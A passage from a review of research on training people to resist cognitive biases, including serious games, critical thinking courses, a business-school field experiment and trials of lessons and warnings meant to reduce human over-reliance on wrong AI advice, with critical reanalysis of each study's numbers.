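| Bias blind spot | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.24 |

A second session clearly improved retention only for confirmation bias. This benefit did not appear on the day of training, so only a follow-up test could detect it. The students who played twice also spent about 77 minutes on the game, compared with 43 for those who played once, so the benefit may come from the extra playing time and not from the gap between sessions. Including a group that played for 77 minutes in one sitting would have separated these two explanations.

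Only 199 of the 335 students took the eight-week test (53% of those who had played once and 61% of those who had played twice), so the columns for the two tests cover partly different people. If the missing students had lost all their improvement on confirmation bias, the eight-week figures would fall to roughly 0.16 for playing once and 0.55 for playing twice, and playing twice would still have the larger effect.

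Clegg and colleagues also checked for practice effects by giving 20 other people the test twice without training. Their scores hardly changed. However, they took the two tests in quick succession, with some math problems in between, so the check cannot rule out a delayed gain like the one in the Sirius evaluation.

An independent laboratory then tested the game using its own questions, which the game's designers had not seen. It compared 53 people who played the game twice with 58 who watched the video. After eight weeks, confirmation bias had fallen by 33% in the game group and 16% in the video group, and bias blind spot had fallen by 27% and 11%. The reductions had been smaller just after training (24% and 14% for confirmation bias, 17% and 4% for bias blind spot), though nobody had received further training since. Practice or selective dropout could explain the increase, but neither would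 as easily explain why the game group stayed ahead.

*Effective Mitigation of Anchoring Bias, Projection Bias, and Representativeness Bias* (Clegg, McKernan and colleagues, 2015) reports a companion trial that dealt with anchoring. People played a new game once, played it twice 10 to 12 days apart, or watched a video, and took a test 12 weeks later. The researchers report better results from the game overall. Korteling and colleagues add that playing twice did no better than playing once at the immediate test and was better only after 12 weeks. However, they discard the anchoring results because answers to the anchoring questions were too inconsistent with one another.

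Another team built *MACBETH*, a game in which the player is an intelligence analyst who must work out who is planning a terrorist attack, where and how. Dunbar, Jensen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigation of Cognitive Bias with a Serious Game*, recruited 508 students for their first experiment, and 411 took the test eight weeks later. On a scale from 0 to 28, with higher scores meaning less confirmation bias, those who played twice averaged 15.13 just after training and 14.68 at eight weeks. Those who played once averaged 11.50 and 12.39, and those who watched a video averaged 9.08 and 9.84. Playing twice made no difference to the fundamental attribution error. It also didn't matter whether players got feedback immediately or at the end of a scenario, or whether a session lasted 30 minutes or 60, though longer play reduced confirmation bias in a second experiment.

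Students who played *MACBETH* twice took a test after each session, so they took one more test than those who played once. Some of their advantage may come from that extra practice. Clegg and colleagues avoided this problem in the 2014 trial by testing people only after their final session.

Bessarabova and colleagues, in *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Videogame*, report three experiments with *MACBETH*, each with more than 600 students. In the first, the average score for bias blind spot fell from 2.76 before training to 1.84 just after it, and was 1.63 eight weeks later. Students' ability to recognise the bias in a story rose from 1.04 to 1.45 out of 3 just after training, but fell to 1.16 by eight weeks. The results of the second experiment were similar. In the Pittsburgh trial of *Missing*, people also forgot much of what they had learned about recognising biases but kept most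 of their improvement on anchoring. A quiz on definitions is therefore a poor substitute for retesting the bias itself. But everyone in the first two *MACBETH* experiments played the game, so some of the lasting improvement in bias blind spot may again come from repeated testing.

The effect of a second session was inconsistent. In the first experiment, people who had played twice showed less bias blind spot just afterwards than people who had played once (1.45 against 2.25). In the second experiment they showed more (2.24 against 1.34), although Korteling and colleagues report this result as also favouring playing twice. Neither difference was clear after eight weeks.

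### Twelve studies with a good deal of overlap

Korteling and colleagues searched four databases for debiasing trials that tested people at least two weeks after training, or that measured their behaviour in a realistic setting unlike the training. Of 52 papers, 12 qualified. All 12 measured retention, up to 12 weeks after training, and together they describe 17 experiments. Only one, which used a business case, also met the reviewers' standard for transfer to a different setting.

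Eleven of the 12 papers are about games or videos, and nearly all of those cover the six biases of the Sirius programme. The first experiment by Dunbar and colleagues and the second by Bessarabova and colleagues are probably the same experiment, with different biases reported in each paper. Both had the same design, paid students the same amounts and included students aged 18 to 55, with average ages of 21.30 and 21.35. Rhodes and colleagues also tested games that appear in other papers on the list. Because of this overlap, the agreement among the papers is weaker support than 12 separate investigations would give.

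Most of the papers report that games still had an effect at the last test and did better than videos. Korteling and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is "insufficient evidence" that such training will substantially improve decisions in real life, and they ask for follow-ups of at least a year. They also argue that the scarcity of lasting effects makes sense if biases come from the way the brain works. On their account, the brain can't erase a number it has taken in, so the number will always have some influence on later judgements. Even if that is true, training might still be useful, since a person could learn to correct for an influence she can't remove.

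Their conclusion about real-life decisions is fair, but they go too far in saying that the unreliable tests rule out any conclusion about anchoring. As in the Pittsburgh trial, an unreliable test is more likely to hide an average improvement than to create one, so the lack of untrained groups is a better reason to doubt the anchoring results.

Only one of the 17 experiments in the review measured overconfidence, so the review offers almost no evidence on it. The reviewers searched for "debiasing" and "bias mitigation" and excluded studies that aimed to improve judgement more broadly, so they could have missed relevant work on calibration.

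### Three hours or a semester

The experiment that measured overconfidence is also the only one of the 17 that did not use a game or a video. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 154 Hungarian students to one of two three-hour courses or to no training. Both courses covered ten biases, including anchoring, overconfidence and the sunk cost fallacy (sticking with a plan because of what one has already spent on it).

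One course explained the biases and how to counter them. In the other, which used analogies, students first saw which questions they had got wrong on a test. For each bias, they then compared examples that looked different and worked out what the examples had in common. They recalled occasions when they had made the same mistake, learned a way to avoid it, and predicted when they would use that method.

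Four weeks later, everyone took a different version of the test. The students who had learned by analogy did better on a combined score for four statistical errors, such as ignoring the size of a sample. Neither course had a significant lasting effect on any single bias, including anchoring and overconfidence.

The researchers compared scores before the training with scores four weeks after it, so the results don't show whether students forgot what they had learned or never learned it. With about 50 people in each group, the trial could also have missed effects of up to about half a standard deviation. The training covered ten biases in three hours, or about 18 minutes each.

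Bishop, Feltz and Conway, in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied much more training, a semester-long course in critical thinking. They compared 113 American students who took it with 284 who took other introductory philosophy courses. The critical thinking course taught five rules, one of which was not to infer a cause from a correlation alone. For each rule, students first saw easy cases and agreed to the rule in front of their classmates. They practised it for the rest of the semester on harder cases, mixed with cases for the other rules. Each rule had a rhyme, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses", a reminder that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

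The test had one question per rule. In one question, crime in Moldova falls by 3% in the two years after a new law, and students rate from 1 to 7 how strong a reason this is to believe that the law reduced crime. All the students answered the same questions at the start and end of the semester. Sixteen months later, 94 of them (28 trained and 66 untrained) answered new questions.

The table shows how far the trained students among those 94 led, in points on the seven-point scale, after subtracting any lead they had at the start.

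| Rule | End of course | 16 months later | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation is not cause | 2.16 | 1.81 | 84% |
| Regression to the mean | 2.82 | 1.07 | 38% |
| Sunk costs | 3.04 | 1.51 | 50% |
| Opportunity costs | 3.27 | 2.84 | 87% |

On the remaining rule, which concerned the gambler's fallacy, both groups did well from the start and the course made no clear difference.

Interpreting these results requires a comparison with the untrained students. On the question about correlation, the trained students' average rose from 2.32 at the end of the course to 3.39 at the follow-up. The untrained students' average also rose, from 4.26 to 4.98, so the trained students' scores probably rose because the new question was more tempting, not because they had forgotten their training.

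Bishop and colleagues write that effects of more than 0.80 standard deviations persisted for 16 months. They calculated those figures from the pattern across all three tests, including the large gains at the end of the course. At the follow-up alone, the two groups differed by roughly 0.6 to 1.5 standard deviations on the four rules, which is still large for this field.

Three-quarters of the students did not answer the follow-up. The trained students who answered had scored about the same at the end of the course as the rest of their class. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the others remembered as much. If every trained student who didn't answer had lost the entire benefit, the trained students' leads at 16 months would shrink to between about 0.3 and 0.7 points.

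To check whether the trained students had become more suspicious of arguments in general, the researchers included two that gave good reasons for their conclusions. At 16 months, the trained students rated these a little lower than the untrained students did, by 0.5 and 0.4 points after adjusting for the first test. Growing suspicion could therefore explain a fair part of the smallest lead in the table, but not most of the others.

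The gap between these results and those of Aczel and colleagues could come from the amount of training or from the study design. Bishop and colleagues did not assign students to courses at random, so those who chose critical thinking may have been readier to learn it, although they started with scores similar to everyone else's. The follow-up questions are a bigger worry. They had the same format as the earlier tests and came from the researchers, one of whom had taught the course. That may have reminded former students of the rules, so the results show only what they could still do with a cue.

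Sample size does not explain the gap, because even with 50 people per group, Aczel and colleagues would probably have detected effects from their three-hour courses as large as most of those Bishop and colleagues found. Both trials also tested the sunk cost bias. The most plausible reason for the difference is a semester of practice, with quizzes and a grade at stake, though nobody has tested this by randomly assigning people to a short or a long version of the same course. Researchers did randomly vary the amount of training with the games, and doubling it helped people retain their improvement on confirmation bias but did little for the fundamental attribution error or bias blind spot.

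More practice may work best for errors that a simple rule can identify. A student who remembers that past spending is irrelevant can ignore a sunk cost, but a rater who remembers that an AI's score may sway her still has to judge how far to move from it. The semester course did not cover anchoring or overconfidence. The nearest equivalent for overconfidence is Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 11 sessions of feedback, and the people who completed them may have looked well calibrated later only because the test happened to suit them. In these trials, people had at most a few hours of training on anchoring and other biases combined, and the longest follow-up was 12 weeks.

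## Field experiments: does training carry over to real decisions

Most people in the trials of games and feedback took tests that closely resembled their training. Psychologists call improvement on new problems of the kind used in training near transfer. Far transfer is improvement on a different task in a different setting, without a reminder of the training. A developer that trains its raters on general decision problems is relying on far transfer. For example, a rater may have practised on questions about city populations, then have to apply the lesson when rating a chatbot's advice about a tenancy, late in the day and with nobody mentioning bias.

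### Noticing that a rule applies

According to the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West, a person who knows a rule must also notice that the situation calls for it and be able to set aside the answer that first came to mind. The trained forecasters who improved on real events could easily notice when to apply their training, since they had taken the module in order to forecast.

Bishop and colleagues, who ran the semester-long course in critical thinking, suspect that people already follow rules of reasoning in easy cases and go wrong mainly because they don't recognise the harder ones. For example, whether capital punishment deters murder and whether an exercise regimen works are the same kind of question, and a correlation alone proves little about either. But a person may settle the first by her politics and the second by her own experience at the gym. Bishop and colleagues designed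 the course's months of mixed practice around this idea, but did not test it separately from other explanations.

Daniel Kahneman doubted that training could solve the problem. "Unfortunately, the world doesn't provide cues," he said in a 2018 interview quoted in *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024). A rater who learned about anchors from a character's question about Facebook would have to recognize, without a cue, that the AI's score beside an essay is also an anchor.

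### The same training in a game and on paper

Poos, van den Bosch and Janssen (2017), in *Battling bias*, tested both kinds of transfer in one experiment. Half of their 80 participants played a commercial Sherlock Holmes game, and the other half read the same story on paper. Half of each group received training during the first of two murder cases. At six points, "Hercule Poirot" identified a guess by Holmes that might be biased, explained how such mistakes arise and how to avoid them, and set an exercise. To avoid confirmation bias, for example, people learned to find a key assumption behind their theory, imagine how it could be false, and check.

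The researchers measured near transfer with questions about the second murder case, and far transfer with short problems unrelated to the story. In one of these problems, a colleague has cycled to work, and you suspect she did so because she likes exercise. It counts as biased to choose to find out whether she thinks exercise is important rather than whether her car has broken down.

Training reduced the fundamental attribution error only within the story (near transfer), where 10% of trained people's answers were biased, compared with 22% of untrained people's. It reduced confirmation bias only outside the story (far transfer), where the share of biased answers fell from 62% to 45% among trained people and stayed at 68% among untrained people.

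Poos and colleagues suggest that the detailed story made people think harder about the suspects' circumstances, which reduced the attribution error, but also made Holmes's theories too convincing to resist. They use the story's detail to explain both a success and a failure, so their explanation is best treated as a guess. With 80 people and four comparisons, some of the pattern may be chance. The unrelated problems were also an easy test of far transfer, because people solved them in the same session as the training and a question such as "How would you check whether your assumption is right?" is close to a reminder.

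The paper version worked as well as the game and took about two hours instead of four. Earlier trials had compared games with videos that taught different material, but here both groups got the same story, explanations and exercises. Readers found the story as absorbing as players did. Interaction apparently added little to the lessons. However, each trained group had only 20 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between them, of about 0.9 standard deviations.

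### An unannounced business case

The best evidence for far transfer comes from a business school in Paris. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested graduate students who did not know they were being tested for bias. The students had signed up for a free session that the school said could improve their "managerial decision-making ability". They spent 80 to 100 minutes playing *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the companion to the game about anchoring. This game covers confirmation bias, the fundamental attribution error and bias blind spot.

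Before or after this session, each student solved a business case in an ordinary class. The case was not on the syllabus, a different teacher ran it, and nobody connected it with the game. In the case, the student leads a motor-racing team and must either race, at the risk of an expensive engine failure, or withdraw and accept a guaranteed loss.

The story and the payoffs make racing look attractive. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, with no clear pattern. A second graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures of races without a failure. Readers must compare the two to see that engines fail in the cold and that failure is almost certain at that day's temperature. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

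The researchers excluded 26 students who were not certain that the case was new to them. Of the other 290, 182 had played the training game before solving the case and 108 had not. The worse choice was to race, and 72.2% of the untrained students chose it, compared with 58.8% of the trained students.

The difference is 13.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 24. This is 19% of the untrained students' rate (13.4 ÷ 72.2). The article as first published gives 29%, as do the accepted manuscript (*Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, 2019), the 2024 article by the same researchers, and *Debiasing Your Decisions*, a news item from the Association for Psychological Science. The 29% seems to be an arithmetic error, because all the versions that report the two proportions give the same ones. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves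 Decision Making in the Field* on the website of the association, which publishes the journal, now gives the correct 19%.

In other words, the school had to train seven or eight students to change one decision, and most trained students still chose to race.

### Who trained first, and how long before

Students chose their own session from those offered over 20 days, and the date of the case in their course determined whether they counted as trained, so the groups were not randomly assigned. Keener students may have chosen earlier sessions. The trained students did score higher on three puzzles whose intuitive answers are wrong (2.44 correct on average, against 2.18). They took this test after the game, so the game could have caused the difference, though the training by Poos and colleagues had no effect on a similar test.

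Sellier and colleagues make two replies. The effect remained when they adjusted for scores on the puzzles, grades, work experience, sex and command of English. It was also at least as large among students who had played close to the date of the case, who should have been more alike. Among the 94 who played within three days of the case, 48.0% of trained students and 72.7% of untrained students chose to race. Among the 50 who played within a day, the figures were 50.0% and 85.7%. This second reply is the most persuasive part of the study, but the samples overlap, and the percentages imply that the one-day sample included only 14 untrained students, of whom 12 raced.

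The gap between game and case averaged 18 days, but it was at most 11 days for 125 students and 43 to 52 days for the other 57. In the first group 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% in the second. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference and conclude that the training's effect had not weakened. With groups of this size, though, the results are also compatible with the second group having lost the whole benefit.

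That second group also lacks a good comparison. Its members solved the case after all the game sessions had ended, so the only untrained students in their classes were those who had missed their session, and only 22 students in the whole study had missed one. Most of the untrained students were therefore in other classes, and perhaps in other degree programmes, which the researchers did not adjust for.

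### A better search for evidence, or more caution?

One objection is that the students learned a rule that happened to fit the case, rather than becoming better at making decisions. The game trained players to look for evidence against their own hypothesis, and in the case the attractive hypothesis was wrong and the evidence against it was in the second graph.

The students at least had to see that the habit was relevant to the case. The game taught it through three kinds of problem: testing an if-then rule with cards, finding out which ingredient made a cake turn out well, and choosing questions that would reveal whether someone is an extravert. None of these looks much like the case, which involved two graphs about engines. If some students connected the game with the case without a hint, they did what far transfer requires.

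The students' written justifications offer some further support. Two coders who did not know which students had trained counted the arguments for and against racing. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) and slightly more against it (1.23, compared with 1.08), though the second difference could easily be chance. Once the researchers accounted for the number of arguments on each side, training had no further significant effect on the decision. They conclude that training worked by making people less one-sided in their search for reasons.

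This analysis is weaker than it seems, because a student who has already decided to race will naturally write down reasons for racing. Those arguments would then predict the decision almost perfectly in a statistical model, even if they had not influenced it. Sellier and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

The coders also rated how much each student had used temperature, the factor that the right answer depends on. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. If training had led many more students to discover the pattern in the graphs, we might expect trained students to have written more about temperature. But the ratings also counted mistaken arguments that temperature did not matter, so trained students could have used the evidence better without using it more often.

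Another possibility is that the game only made people more cautious. The researchers tested this by adding students' confidence in their decisions to the model, and the effect of training remained barely significant (p = .047). But confidence is a poor measure of caution, since a cautious person can be sure that withdrawing is right. A better test would give some students a version of the case in which the full data showed that cold did not matter and racing was the right choice. People who had learned to search for evidence would choose to race more often in that version than in the original, while those who had only become cautious would withdraw in both.

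Training reduced confidence by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale from 50% to 100%, or about 3.6 percentage points, which was a small improvement. Only 41% of the trained students chose correctly, so they would have been overconfident by an average of 9 percentage points even if they had all given the lowest possible rating.

This is the only experiment that met the standard for transfer that Korteling and colleagues set in their review. However, it was a classroom exercise with imaginary money, and in 2024 Sellier and colleagues wrote that other researchers needed to replicate it in other domains.

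### National risk analysts and students

In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used the racing case as part of the training itself. They trained 71 analysts who had contributed to a national assessment of risks such as floods, pandemics and war in a European country they agreed not to name. This was more than half of the country's analysts doing such work. They also trained 118 master's students taking courses about risk.

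Each session took about 40 minutes and included a 15-minute scripted lecture on biases and a group exercise on the racing case. Participants filled in one questionnaire measuring confirmation bias before the session and another after it, with some questions about national risks and some about everyday matters. The researchers counterbalanced the two questionnaires, and 56 analysts and 116 students completed both.

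Confirmation bias fell in both groups, with no sign that either improved more than the other. The reported statistics imply an effect size (d) of roughly 0.35, calculated as Morewedge and colleagues did. Even at their lowest, the analysts' average scores still corresponded to biased answers on about 35% of questions, and the students' to about 45%.

The analysts were less biased than the students even before the training. The researchers had expected this only for questions about national risks, but it held equally for everyday questions. They suggest that expertise reduces bias more broadly than psychologists had thought. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, education and earlier knowledge of biases. However, the analysts were 43 years old on average and the students 23, with little overlap, so no adjustment can cleanly separate expertise from age. Governments may also choose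 analysts who already reason well.

The lack of an untrained group is a more basic weakness of the training result, because practice could explain some of the improvement. Everyone took the second questionnaire straight after the session, and nobody checked whether the analysts' later risk assessments improved. The study therefore shows that near transfer can follow a short session in experts as well as students, but it adds little to the evidence from Paris on far transfer.

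The analysts and students also rated themselves as less biased than other people, before and after the training. These self-ratings had no detectable relation to how biased each person was. If raters are similar, a developer cannot find out who needs training by asking them.

### Doctors, teachers and learners

Clinicians diagnosing patients, like people rating AI outputs, make many judgments, often with someone else's suggested answer in front of them. Tung and Melchiorre (2022), in *Debiasing and Educational Interventions in Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 17 studies of attempts to reduce bias in diagnosis. Eight reported more accurate diagnoses, five reported no improvement, and four measured something else, such as knowledge of biases. Of the seven studies that the reviewers rated as good, five reported more accurate diagnoses.

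In one of the failures, a controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues (2014), teaching medical students to examine their own reasoning did not reduce diagnostic errors. Tung and Melchiorre write that it is unclear whether doctors would remember to use methods like these with real patients. The 17 studies do not show whether they would, because those that measured diagnosis used written cases and none had a long-term follow-up. Only 30 of the 1,530 participants were fully qualified senior doctors.

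The closest thing to a field test involved a checklist meant to reduce bias. Hospital doctors said they liked it but seldom used it. Even with the checklist within reach, they first had to decide that a case called for it.

Training was more successful when it taught medicine, with little about bias. Mamede and colleagues (2020) trained junior doctors to tell apart diseases that look alike, and this protected them against availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. Knowledge also mattered for the workers who missed errors in emissions reports because they did not know the accounting rules. People with the relevant knowledge may not need to notice a bias, because they can see the right answer more easily.

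A brief video can sometimes have wider effects. In *Mitigating cognitive biases in higher education contexts through a brief video-based intervention*, Stoycheff describes an experiment on 21 biases with 1,038 teachers and learners in more than one country. Everyone watched a plausible university scene designed to provoke a bias. A randomly chosen group then saw an extra segment with information that changed how the situation looked.

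The extra segment reduced biased decisions by 0.51 standard deviations among teachers and by 0.11 among students. It helped students only if the video had subtitles in their native language, so some of those without such subtitles may not have understood it. These figures are hard to interpret because the segment supplied new facts about the scene, and people can change their minds in response to new facts without becoming less biased.

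The later tasks avoid that problem because they were unrelated to the scenes. On these tasks, teachers who had seen the extra segment showed less bias than other teachers, but learners showed no such benefit. Teachers may have had more experience to relate the stories to. However, a significant effect in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ, and testing 21 biases in several subgroups creates many opportunities for a significant result to occur by chance.

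### How rating work compares

Rating shares several features with the cases in which training helped:

- The hypothesis to test is already in view. An AI suggestion plays the same part as Holmes's conjecture or the plan to race, so "look for what would make this wrong" applies to every item.
- The evidence is sometimes close at hand, as when a rater can check a figure against the table it came from.
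- The task repeats. A developer can train raters on the very kind of item they will see, and then near transfer is enough.

The developer also designs the rating form, so the developer can supply the cue that Kahneman thought was missing. For example, the form could require raters to enter a reason against their verdict. Raters could fill in the box carelessly, but they could not skip it the way the doctors skipped their checklist.

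The Paris training probably also benefited from features that rating lacks. In the Paris study, the attractive choice was wrong for everyone, whereas most AI suggestions may be right. If training makes a rater 13 percentage points more likely to reject any suggestion, and the AI is right on 90 items in 100, she will catch about one more error and wrongly reject about 12 more correct answers. The Paris study cannot rule out that training produced this kind of general caution, because it included no case in which the attractive choice was right.

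The students also spent part of a class on a single decision, while a rater may make hundreds in a day. The case contained all the information they needed, but a rater who judges surgical or legal advice may lack the knowledge to recognise evidence against it.

These field and classroom studies also had a different target. None isolated an effect on anchoring, and only the Paris study reported a change in confidence, based on one decision per student. Looking for evidence against a hypothesis can help a person decide whether to drop it, but not how far to move from an AI's score or how confident to be.

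## Trials that train people before they receive AI advice

The most direct way to test training for raters is to train some people, give everyone AI suggestions, some of them wrong, and compare which ones the trained and untrained people accept. Researchers have tested short lessons, warnings and practice this way. Few of the participants rate AI outputs for a living, but the tasks are closer to rating than a quiz about anchors is. In most of these trials, the trained people accepted somewhat fewer wrong suggestions, though it is harder to establish why.

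### Better discrimination or general suspicion

A rater can reduce her over-reliance by getting better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, or simply by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. Its measure of discrimination is called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of right suggestions accepted) − z(share of wrong suggestions accepted)

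The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1. A rater who accepts 84% of right suggestions and 50% of wrong ones therefore has a d′ of about 1. If she becomes more suspicious and accepts only 50% of the right ones and 16% of the wrong ones, her over-reliance falls by 34 points, but her d′ is still about 1 because she is no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

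By this measure, the course did not help the rater in the earlier example of 100 labels. Her over-reliance fell from 60% to 40%, but her d′ went from 1.4 to 1.3.

A d′ calculated from a group's averages is approximate, because people differ in how readily they accept suggestions. It is still a useful check on trials that report over-reliance and under-reliance separately.

### Lessons about how AI systems work

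The shortest lesson was a text about ChatGPT that took about four minutes to read. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave it to 19 Estonian pupils in their last year of school, while 17 others read only its general introduction. The full text explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next piece of text, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave tips on using it.

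The pupils then solved eight maths puzzles, each shown with a real ChatGPT answer and its reasoning. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. For each puzzle, pupils could adopt ChatGPT's answer or choose one of four alternatives.

Overall, the pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The trained pupils adopted 49% and the untrained ones 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the trained pupils rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% for the untrained, a statistically significant difference. The averages give a d′ of about 0.4 for the trained pupils and 0.7 for the untrained. The text seems to have made pupils more suspicious without helping them find errors.

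Puppart and Aru doubt this explanation because general suspicion should have lowered over-reliance too. But over-reliance fell by 7 points, and with so few pupils the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. The trial therefore can't rule out that the text affected over-reliance, and it doesn't support their remark that the effect would probably be small even if a larger study found one.

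The data on timing also fit general suspicion. Pupils who took longer to decide adopted fewer wrong answers, which Puppart and Aru take as a sign that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. But these pupils also rejected more right answers, and they should have rejected fewer if slow thinking had improved their judgement.

Rejecting a wrong answer helped little unless the pupil could solve the puzzle. Pupils rejected 69 wrong answers but then found the right one only 22 times, little better than guessing among four options. Overall, they got 43% of the puzzles right, while accepting every ChatGPT answer would have scored 50%. Puppart and Aru do not report overall scores separately for trained and untrained pupils. If both groups did equally well after rejecting a wrong answer, the trained pupils got about 40% right and the untrained pupils about 47%.

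Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments with more encouraging results. In Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In Chiang and Yin (2021), a short warning that a model did worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated AI systems in such experiments differently from ChatGPT. A trial with 36 pupils is too small to overturn the earlier results, but it shows that they are not easy to reproduce with a chatbot.

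In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a longer lesson with more practice. Pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school took a two-hour class on how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Small groups received a goal and a draft prompt (the request a person types into a chatbot). They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and improved the prompt. None of the practice used the science problems that came later.

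Two days after the class, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not taken it solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. The researchers wrote a suggested prompt for each problem and, without the pupils' knowledge, left out information that the chatbot needed from three of the six. Because the pupils were accepting or rejecting prompts rather than AI answers, accepting a poor prompt is only roughly equivalent to relying too much on an AI's answer.

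Trained pupils accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% among untrained pupils, and 74% of the good prompts, compared with 79%. This is weak evidence that training helped pupils tell good prompts from poor ones. The average d′, which measures that ability, was 0.53 for trained pupils and 0.28 for untrained ones, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. Trained pupils' acceptance was significantly lower only for poor prompts, but a direct test found no significant difference between the reductions for poor and good prompts (p = .228).

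The pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers are more relevant to raters, and the result was clearer. Both groups were more likely to call an answer correct when it came from a good prompt, and the odds ratio for this was about 2.5 times as large among trained pupils (p = .012). This suggests that trained pupils were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but Clerc and colleagues compared answers by the type of prompt behind them, not by whether each answer was right. They also included only prompts that the pupils had accepted. Trained pupils had turned down about half of the poor prompts, so the two groups judged somewhat different sets of answers.

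Trained pupils were also more likely to ask a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt (59% against 28%). Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3. Clerc and colleagues report that this difference is significant on a rank-based test (p = .040), but a 95% confidence interval for the difference in means includes zero.

The biggest problem is that the researchers assigned whole classes to groups according to the timetable, so the trained classes may have been better at science to begin with, and there was no earlier science test to check this. The statistical tests treated pupils as individually assigned, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Also, 27 pupils took the class but missed the problem session, and those who attended may have been keener.

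Even people with far more training can still be misled by wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate a chatbot's output. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the group with error-free recommendations. If all the harm fell on the three altered cases, the errors lowered the scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points.

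Every physician in this trial had taken the training, so the trial can't show how much, if at all, it reduced the effect of the errors on their performance. The trial shows only that the errors still affected the physicians after 20 hours of instruction.

### Warnings about errors

A warning is much easier to give than a lesson, since a developer can print it at the top of a rating form. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether urging people to be sceptical helps. They had 131 German speakers classify 216 images, first alone and later with advice from a supposed AI system. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by a rule they had to work out from examples. The others judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and finally returned to 90%.

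The researchers told everyone that the AI was very good at the task but could make mistakes. They also told one group that the AI's errors might be obvious to a human and that intuition was useful for spotting the less obvious ones. They advised this group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The cautioned group agreed with 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice, while the other group agreed with 46% and 86%. Both groups were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong (d′ ≈ 1.2). Peters and Scharlau also ran a more sensitive analysis that compared each person's performance with and without the AI. Cautioned people gained slightly less from right advice, and there was no clear sign that wrong advice hurt them less. So the instruction had at most a small effect, which looks more like general suspicion of the advice than a better ability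 to tell right advice from wrong.

By Peters and Scharlau's counts, both groups classified 79% of the images correctly with the AI's advice, up from about 66% alone. They would have got 80% by copying the AI every time, so they added little to its advice.

In the same counts, people working alone misjudged 33% of the images for which they later received wrong advice, and they misjudged 45% with the advice. The wrong advice therefore added about 12 percentage points to their error rate. Most of the agreement counted as over-reliance would probably have occurred without any AI.

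Another trial shows that people can follow a warning without making better decisions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, overrating two and underrating one for each job. One group read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. Another read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A third group read neither message.

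People warned about errors checked more, at least by some measures. In the first task they opened an average of 15 detailed pages about the applicants, compared with 8 in the group without a message. In the second they spent about twice as long reading the applicants' interviews with a chatbot. But they did not choose better applicants. They picked an average of 4.39 of the best five in both tasks, while the group without a message picked 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. Scores this high left little room for improvement. The warning also included the fact that AI had produced the ratings, which was not in the third group's instructions, so that information may partly explain the extra checking.

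The warned group nevertheless rated its own decisions more highly (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72). This could be a step towards overconfidence if checking more made people feel surer without making them more accurate. But two of the four questions in this rating were about whether people had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings unchecked, so part of the difference may accurately reflect the extra checking.

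The message about responsibility made people feel more responsible, but they neither checked more nor chose better. *Check the box!* describes earlier research in which people who knew in advance that they were responsible for a decision checked more and decided better. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so a reminder has little effect. If so, the message might have more effect on raters who think nobody reads their verdicts.

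Vicente and Matute (2026) report the most encouraging result in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. They asked 175 students to classify pictures of invented tissue samples as positive or negative, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 of the 60 samples and the wrong answer for the other ten, which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

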